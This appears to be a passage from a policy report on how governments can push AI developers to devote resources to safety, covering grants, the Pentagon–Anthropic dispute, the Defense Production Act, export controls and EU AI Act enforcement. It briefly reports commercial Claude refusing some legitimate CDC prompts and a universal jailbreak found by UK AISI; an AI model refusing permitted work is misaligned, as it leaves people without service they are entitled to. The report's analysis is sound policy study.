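A government body can fund safety research even if it can't order anyone to do it. In July 2025 the British government launched the Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, with an initial £15 million. The project offers grants of up to £1 million for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Amazon Web Services contributed computing credits, and the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Anthropic and several charities and public research funders also backed the project. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million, and the total reached about £27 million (roughly $36 million). By then the Alignment Project had selected about 60 research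 projects in eight countries.

Payment adds a term to the condition for compliance. Let $S$ be a sum that the holder receives only if it does the work. It complies when

$$b + S + pF > c.$$

In a hypothetical example, a university team could spend two years on alignment or on another subject. Choosing alignment would cost the team the equivalent of £400,000 in lost funding and publications ($c$), and the team values the alignment work itself at £150,000 ($b$). Nobody can punish the team for choosing the other subject, so $F$ is zero. A grant of more than £250,000 would therefore be enough to make the team choose alignment.

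The developer in the example at the start of this report needed $150 million a year to move part of its compute to safety. The Alignment Project's entire funding would cover about a quarter of that for one year, and CAISSI's appropriation would cover a fifteenth. Grants of this size can redirect academics and small research groups, which give up little money by switching, but they can hardly redirect a frontier developer.

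The project therefore takes the more realistic course of accepting developers' money and computing credits and letting public officials and outside experts help decide which research to support. A developer that contributes gives up control over a small part of its resources, which developers seldom do otherwise. The amounts are tiny compared with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, but OpenAI's managers could turn down its safety team's requests every quarter, and they have no such power over a grant the project has already paid.

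UK AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support a fund that it runs, which could raise doubts about its independence. METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations to avoid such doubts. The companies' contributions to the fund are small beside UK AISI's budget, and they pay for outside research rather than the institute's testers. But an institute that depended more heavily on developers' gifts would find it harder to publish results that those developers disliked.

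Grants can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. In the example, a team that valued alignment at £450,000 would have chosen it without a grant, and the fund can't see that value on the application form. Researchers have an incentive to describe existing work as alignment, much as a developer with a quota would relabel its compute. A fund can limit this by paying in stages and having specialists review the results, though this takes staff time. It must also find experienced people to fund. If the same few hundred researchers receive offers from developers, universities and governments, extra money may raise their pay more than it increases the amount of research.

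The American administration has used payment much less for this purpose. Its June order directed OMB to look for grant money for vulnerability detection, and the White House has commissioned the president's council of science advisers to write a report on risks. CAISSI could hardly run a fund like Britain's Alignment Project, whose £27 million is more than three times CAISSI's yearly appropriation.

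### Does UK AISI achieve more than CAISSI?

On the public evidence, UK AISI outperforms CAISI, at least in finding flaws. The developers' documents that credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities list none found by CAISI. The publication Transformer made this comparison while arguing for a stronger American agency, but the documents come from the developers themselves.

But that count probably understates CAISI's work, because developers choose which findings to publish. CAISI concentrates on national security and does some of its testing on classified systems, so its most serious results may never appear in a public document. Since June it has been unable to publish its assessments itself. The flaws its staff found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 show that they can do similar work. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations led a developer to change something.

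UK AISI also has nearly six times as much money as CAISI, so one would expect it to find more. It is almost impossible to tell whether it achieves more for each pound, because CAISI discloses so little.

The vulnerabilities that government testers find have a modest effect on how developers use their own resources. When testers report a flaw, the company has to take engineers off other work to fix it, so the report directs some safety effort, typically for a limited time. A larger commitment, such as a fixed share of compute for safety research, would take much more of the company's resources, and a test result alone gives it little reason to make one.

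Money explains only part of the difference between the two bodies. British ministers and security agencies seem to use the institute's results, whereas the American government removed one director, lost another and stopped the reports. Transformer doubts that a budget as large as UK AISI's would give CAISI the authority it lacks. But giving CAISI that authority could achieve more than it would in Britain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies that the American government can regulate directly. An American official who took CAISI's findings seriously could act on them with legal powers that no British minister has.

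## Can the United States compel an AI developer?

In 2026 the American government tried some of its strongest legal powers on a frontier AI developer, though not to improve safety. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. When the company refused, the government blacklisted it, and two federal courts then disagreed about whether this was legal. Much of this dispute would also be relevant if the government ordered a developer to spend more on safety.

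### The ultimatum of February 2026

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

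That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, directed the department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

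Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could be used to sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

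Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The government carried out its threat to blacklist Anthropic but did not use the Defense Production Act.

The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because a company can hardly be a danger to the supply chain and also so essential that the government must force it to supply. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is the most detailed guide to what the Act would have allowed.

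### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an order that dates one of the formal decisions to 3 March. Anthropic sued in both courts six days later.

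| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the law permit the designation? | No | Yes |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

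In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government justified its three actions solely with a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of them. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon installed it. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it had lost trust in the company because of the company's criticism in the press.

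Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given it a chance to respond first, as the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Her ruling blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. But she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

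The appeals court considered only the designation under Section 4713. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation.

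Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling. On that reading, a supplier without hostile intent can be a risk merely because it limits what its product will do. Both courts could therefore be right about their own statute, but they can't both be right about retaliation, because they were judging the same officials' motives in the same dispute.

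Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the definition in Section 4713, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the panel had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor.

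The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As December 2026 approached, Anthropic was free of the wider bans but still excluded from Pentagon contracts under Section 4713.

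### Why the penalties did not change Anthropic's terms

The Pentagon knew at once that Anthropic had refused its terms, but the ordinary penalty for refusing a customer's terms is losing the contract. This one was worth at most $100 million a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute. A government that wants to influence a developer of that size through its purchases has to buy far more or, as Hegseth tried to do, stop other customers from buying.

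The wider penalty was large. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it did not give way. The condition $b + pF > c$ suggests two reasons. First, the cost of complying ($c$) was more than commercial. Anthropic said dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Second, Anthropic could expect the courts to overturn at least some of the penalty, which lowers $p$.

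A penalty can, however, do damage before a judge removes it. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her early in the case, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to block the Section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The designation therefore applied for more than six months before the court ruled on whether it was legal, a delay that might have forced a smaller developer to settle.

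The Pentagon also had alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of the blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), and Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. It is hard to tell whether punishing Anthropic made other developers comply, because some of its rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

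The government's position is partly reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In a minor incident of this sort in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence of malice or negligence. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it doesn't show that a contractual limit on surveillance could make a deployed model shut down, since Anthropic could not enforce that limit remotely.

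The effect of government pressure on AI safety depends on its aim as well as its strength. In this case, the government was trying to remove safety limits. If the appeals court's reading stands, a developer that restricts its model risks being excluded from military contracts, and it can avoid that risk by removing the restrictions.

### Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

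Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. The Act's main powers of compulsion are in Title I, which revives parts of the system the War Production Board used in the Second World War.

Title I lets the president issue priority orders for defence contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. He can also require companies to accept contracts they would rather refuse.

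Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity to sell and the government wants 10. Under a priority order, the developer supplies those 10 first and can sell the other 90 to anyone. Under an allocation, the government could decide where all 100 go.

Officials use priority orders regularly, including for software. Allocation is much rarer. The government rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used the power since, according to the former military judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the allocation power extends.

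A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, the same as under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but prison would concern its executives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected Anthropic to obey any order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it.

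### First call on an existing service

A priority order for a service that a developer already sells has the firmest legal basis. The government would receive the same product as other customers but be served before them, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute contested its power to require this.

Such an order would help with safety only if a government tester lacked capacity on a model already on sale. CAISI more often needs access to models before release. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", and an unreleased model arguably fits that description. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, can direct the company to accept the order anyway, so the exception may not protect a developer for long. Still, a developer could make a serious argument that the priorities rule does not cover unfinished products.

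The Pentagon's actual demand, for the existing model on different terms, was harder to classify. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, since the model does not change. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. The regulations also let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, again unless the Commerce Department overrules it.

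Bullock thought neither argument was certain to win. Rozenshtein considered the government's position slightly better, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Lin later found, in a ruling against the government, that the limits were purely contractual. That finding would also help the government here, because it is harder to call the unrestricted version a new product if the software is identical with or without the limits.

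### A retrained model

The government might instead demand that a developer train a model to behave differently. In the Anthropic dispute, this would have meant removing safeguards the company had built into Claude. An administration with other priorities could use the same power to demand stronger safeguards against a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

The argument for such a power relies on the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology. A government lawyer could describe retraining as that kind of service. Some federal agencies also hold that the Act lets them make a company accept contracts for products it does not normally supply.

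Baker replied that if Congress had wanted to give the president this power, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of executive claims to very broad powers under ambiguous laws, and it recently rejected the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. Retraining a frontier model would be a much bigger change for a company than new terms of sale, because it would take engineers and chips away from other work.

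In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the government's requests because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on an old law that only fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger legal position against an AI developer, but it would still be asking a company to build something that conflicts with its own product.

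A company could also claim that its training choices are expression, and that an order to change them would force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled this question. If the Court accepted the argument, a developer could use it against an order to add safeguards as well as an order to remove them.

### Compute and staff for safety research

An order to set aside compute resembles wartime rationing more closely than an order to retrain a model does. The chips already exist, they are scarce, and the government would decide how many to use for defence. Data centres easily count as "facilities", and renting out computing power is a service. The Commerce Department's regulations also allow an order called a *set-aside*, which requires a company to reserve capacity for priority orders it has not yet received.

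Somebody then has to place and pay for those orders. A priority rating gets the government's orders filled sooner but does not lower the price. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would rent about 570 H100s for a year and leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic probably had more than a thousand times as many at the end of 2025. A set-aside could solve a chip shortage for public researchers who have money, but it would do little for an agency that cannot afford the chips.

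The government might avoid paying by ordering the developer to use its own compute for its own safety research. The Act's wording gives this some support, since it mentions "facilities" and lets the president set conditions. But officials in the Korean War allocated metal between military and civilian production, whereas a rule about a company's internal research would decide how it uses property that it isn't selling. The company could argue that this is not allocation, or that the government is taking its property for public use and owes it compensation.

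The order would also have to serve national defence, which the Act defines to cover military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Research on preventing AI agents from attacking power grids would probably qualify, but AI safety can also include research that probably would not, such as work on whether a chatbot flatters its users. A broad quota like the one-third that Bengio and colleagues proposed would include plenty of work that is hard to connect with defence.

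Before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing serious disruption. This test could apply if the president tried to ration chips across the whole industry.

Staff are the hardest resource to compel. An order binds the company, but its researchers can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution forbids forced labour. A developer ordered to assign 200 people to safety could transfer employees with little safety experience and keep its best researchers on capabilities, and officials would find it hard to prove that it had chosen the wrong people.

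Inspectors would still have to distinguish safety research from other work. Overall, Title I gives the government a plausible claim to part of a developer's computing capacity, but a much weaker claim to decide what the developer's researchers study.

### The steel seizure of 1952

A president who finds the Act too narrow can't order what it doesn't cover on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorized this, and Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

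The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6–3 that June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but Truman's government had not used it because officials thought it was too slow.

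Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when it has said nothing. A priority order for Claude would have Congress's authorisation. An executive order requiring developers to spend a third of their budgets on safety would not, and a court would probably block it even if the judges thought it wise.

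Jackson's scheme also shows why it matters how each demand is classified under Title I. If retraining a model counts as a service under the Act, the president acts with the authority of Congress; otherwise, his position is closer to Truman's. But Youngstown does not forbid every severe measure against a company. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, and the company won on other grounds.

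### Safety reports, voluntary agreements and the Act's expiry

The government has used the Defense Production Act to promote AI safety once, and only to collect information. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report on the models' training, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Biden relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Some Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

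The reports could not make a developer spend more on safety, but they let officials see its work without relying on its goodwill. A new order could try to also require each developer to report how much compute it uses for safety, which would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise. This requirement would be much easier to defend in court than an order to retrain a model. The government would have to define safety research first, or each developer would use its own definition.

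The Act also allows voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump used it to let arms manufacturers and the Pentagon make voluntary agreements about munitions shortages, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Companies that join such an agreement get some protection from antitrust law. AI developers could in principle use the same provision to agree to devote the same share of their compute to safety. That would reduce their fear of falling behind rivals, but only if all the main developers joined.

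Congress has to keep renewing Title I of the Defense Production Act. In November 2025 it extended the Act to 30 January 2026, after the previous deadline had passed on 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension ran to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

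The powers to set priorities and allocate resources expire, but four other provisions have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies from liability when they obey an order. If Congress missed the December deadline, the government could still host a voluntary agreement between developers but would lose the power that Hegseth threatened to use. A safety research programme lasting several years would need a more dependable legal basis than a law that Congress extends a few months at a time.

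### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different kind of power, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI's tests seem to have played little part in the decision. The department's general authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can require a company to get a licence before sending a controlled item abroad, and can refuse it.

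Export controls can also affect work inside the United States. If a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in California, the rules generally treat this as an export to that person's country. Depending on what a control covers, a developer might have to deny some of its engineers access to a model until it obtained licences for them.

Wilfully breaking these rules carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than under the Defense Production Act. The 2018 law also exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, which Lin used to overturn part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. A developer could still challenge an export control on constitutional grounds, but it would have fewer ways to win.

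The government remained interested in the models despite the controls. At the end of August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos in several sensitive areas. A government can want to use a model while restricting its spread as dangerous, but it is harder to explain why it would want software from a supplier it suspects of sabotage.

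### From stopping a release to directing spending

An export control restricts what a developer may do with a finished model, but it does not require the developer to hire safety researchers or run a particular experiment. However, an official who can withhold permission can ask for something in return. The Attorney General of California obtained promises from OpenAI this way when the company wanted to restructure.

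Suppose a developer would earn $10 million a day from selling a new model abroad, and the government offers an export licence if the developer moves part of its compute to safety research. As in the example at the start of this report, the move would cost the developer a net $150 million. The developer should agree if it expects that refusing would delay sales by more than 15 days. If it expects a judge to lift the export control after ten days, waiting would cost only $100 million, so it should refuse. These figures are invented, but they suggest that even a short delay can give the government more leverage than CAISSI's whole budget.

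The government has already made a similar bargain over chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Critics said that the 2018 law forbids charging fees for licences and that the Constitution forbids taxing exports. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that spent money on its own safety research would not be paying the government. But a condition requiring that spending would still need a clear connection to national security. The Commerce Department could more easily justify a condition about preventing cyberattacks than a general spending target.

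The government's leverage would also be temporary. It could still threaten to withdraw a licence after granting it, but customers and allied governments may by then depend on the model, which would make withdrawal harder. A developer could meet a spending condition until the release and then return its researchers to other work. The government could bargain again before each new release, but commitments renewed only at those points would suit short tests better than research that takes years.

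A control on one company also gives its rivals an advantage. Applying the same condition to every comparable model would remove that advantage and make it harder for officials to use the power to punish a company they dislike.

A more practical condition would require a result and let the developer decide how to spend its resources. The government could refuse a licence until expert testers had failed to bypass a model's safeguards for a fixed number of days. The developer would then have to assign whatever staff and compute the problem needed, and nobody would have to decide which experiments count as safety research. The power to stop a release would thus give the government some influence over spending, but mostly on flaws that testers know how to look for. A developer could fix those flaws, pass the test and still neglect basic research on controlling future systems.

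The effect on safety would also depend on who sets the condition. An official who can hold back a model until the developer adds a safeguard may also be able to hold it back until the developer removes one, and in February the Pentagon demanded that a developer remove a safeguard. Neither the Defense Production Act nor the 2018 export law was written to make AI safe, so each administration can use them to pursue its own idea of national security. Congress could limit that freedom with a statute that names specific safety duties and applies them to every frontier developer.

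## Resources for safety under the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already imposes safety duties on companies that offer the most advanced AI models in Europe, including American developers. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. A code of practice explains in more detail how developers can comply, and one of its measures covers resources for safety. But neither the duties nor the code sets an amount, so the AI Office must work out how much would have been enough before it can penalise a developer for committing too little.

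### Which models count and what Article 55 requires

The strictest duties apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is 100 times the amount at which the AI Office starts to consider a model general-purpose. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

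Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber and physical attack, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The wording in RGPD's *Article 55* also requires developers to consider risks from developing a model, not only from selling or using it.

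None of the four duties mentions staff, money or compute, so a developer that fulfilled all of them on a small budget would comply with the law. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The code's measure on resources

Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its longest chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states in its preamble that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merit significant investment of time and resources". Yoshua Bengio had earlier called for a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but the chapter he helped to write sets no such share.

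The specific promise is in Measure 8.2. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, gives the wording. Companies that sign will ensure that their "management bodies oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and they must include four things:

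- human resources
- financial resources
- access to information and knowledge
- computational resources

Under the code's glossary, a list of this kind is a minimum, so a developer can't provide plenty of money and no compute. But the measure gives no percentage, sum or number of staff for any of the four kinds of resource. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which leaves open how much is necessary.

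Under Measure 8.2, a company's *management body* oversees the allocation of safety resources. The code defines this body as one that both runs the company from day to day and supervises its executives, so it can include managers who want the same chips for other work. At OpenAI, senior managers turned down the safety team's requests for compute, and under this measure the same managers could have helped to oversee that decision.

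Measure 8.1 offers some protection against this. A large developer can satisfy it partly by making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk management and by appointing at least one executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. OpenAI's team relied on Sutskever's personal influence to win arguments over compute. An executive with this job would be formally responsible for raising the matter and could take it to the board committee.

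Measure 8.2 concerns only the risks of a company's own models, whereas OpenAI pledged its 20% to research on controlling systems that did not exist yet. The preamble encourages developers to advance the state of the art in safety, but a developer that did no such long-term research could still argue that it had met the measure.

The code is more precise about testing. Model evaluators must have adequate compute budgets, staffing and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate resources, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds no one suitable. METR and UK AISI get access to OpenAI's models by agreement with the company, while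 signatories of the code have accepted a general obligation to let outsiders test.

### Who signed and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the measure on resources. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. According to Euronews (2025), it argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong approach to AI. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies.

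Meta still has to comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories can instead use the code to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But Samwald and colleagues warn that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

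Measure 8.2 is therefore a voluntary commitment backed by a legal duty. A signatory that gave its risk managers too little compute would probably not commit an offence just by breaching the code. But it would lose its easiest way of proving that it meets Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for breaching that article.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission normally starts by asking questions. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can send a developer a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this, according to the passage from the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A developer that refuses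 them access risks a fine, whereas the American and British testing bodies can only ask for access.

The Commission can then request three kinds of measures from a developer, listed in the European Commission's *Article 93* as it read before the amendments of 2026. The first is to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set basic duties, such as documentation, for all general-purpose models. The second is to mitigate a risk, which the Commission can request only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The third is to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission requests any of these, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer.

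The first kind of measure doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission apparently can't order a developer to enlarge its risk team just because the team is too small. It would first have to evaluate a model and find a serious danger, and the developer might then remove the danger by switching off a feature instead of hiring anyone. The preamble describes the power to request measures more broadly, so a court might let the Commission do more.

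Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores or misleadingly answers a request for information, ignores a requested measure, or withholds access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 55 is one of the Act's rules, so the Commission could fine a developer for breaking it even if the Commission could not order the developer to comply.

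In the invented example at the start of this report, moving compute to safety left a developer $150 million a year worse off. If its turnover were $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, and the developer would comply if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above 25%. But it would save $150 million each year it didn't comply. If the Commission took four years to impose a single fine, those savings would reach $600 million, so even a certain fine would only cancel them out. Taking the model off the market could cost the developer more. If Europe provided a fifth of its turnover and all of that European revenue depended on the model, each month of withdrawal would cost about $330 million in sales.

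### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents developers who deal with the AI Office.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The reported topics do not include safety budgets, though answers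 about external evaluations could reveal how much time and access the evaluators received.

By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered one to change anything. Four months is a short time for an investigation, but some campaigners had wanted a quick start. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

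The Commission also has to consider the American reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The probability $p$ in the condition for compliance therefore depends partly on trade relations. A developer may believe that the AI Office could prove its case and still doubt that the Commission would impose a large fine.

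### How could the AI Office show that resources were inadequate?

Each developer that signs the code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, which describes its safeguards and who is responsible for managing risk. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the developer must also check whether it has followed the framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework, it would have had to record and explain the shortfall every year.

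A sample framework by METR (2025) has separate headings for evaluation resources and resource allocation, which prompts a developer to write something specific under each. A cautious developer could still write only that its resources will be appropriate.

Internal records could provide stronger evidence. Signatories must record key decisions about systemic risk and show those records to the AI Office on request. Suppose a risk executive requested 1,000 chips for an evaluation, management refused, and the evaluation then missed a serious danger. With that refusal on record, the developer would struggle to justify it. The code also requires developers to document the compute they use to train and run a model. But it does not list the compute, money or staff devoted to safety among the required records, so some of the most useful figures may not exist. Employees might provide some of the missing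 information through the AI Office's new whistleblower channel.

The AI Office could also compare developers by asking all of them how many people, chips and working days they devoted to testing their latest models. It could then ask any developer that devoted far less than the rest to explain why. That developer might be able to show that it achieved equal or better safety more efficiently, for which Samwald and colleagues want developers to receive credit. If every developer devoted too little, the comparison would not reveal the shortfall.

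An evaluation under Article 92 would test the model itself. If the AI Office's experts quickly found a danger that the developer had missed, the Office could argue that the developer's testing was inadequate. But this would be weak evidence about resources. For example, the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether OpenAI had too few testers or enough testers looking in the wrong places.

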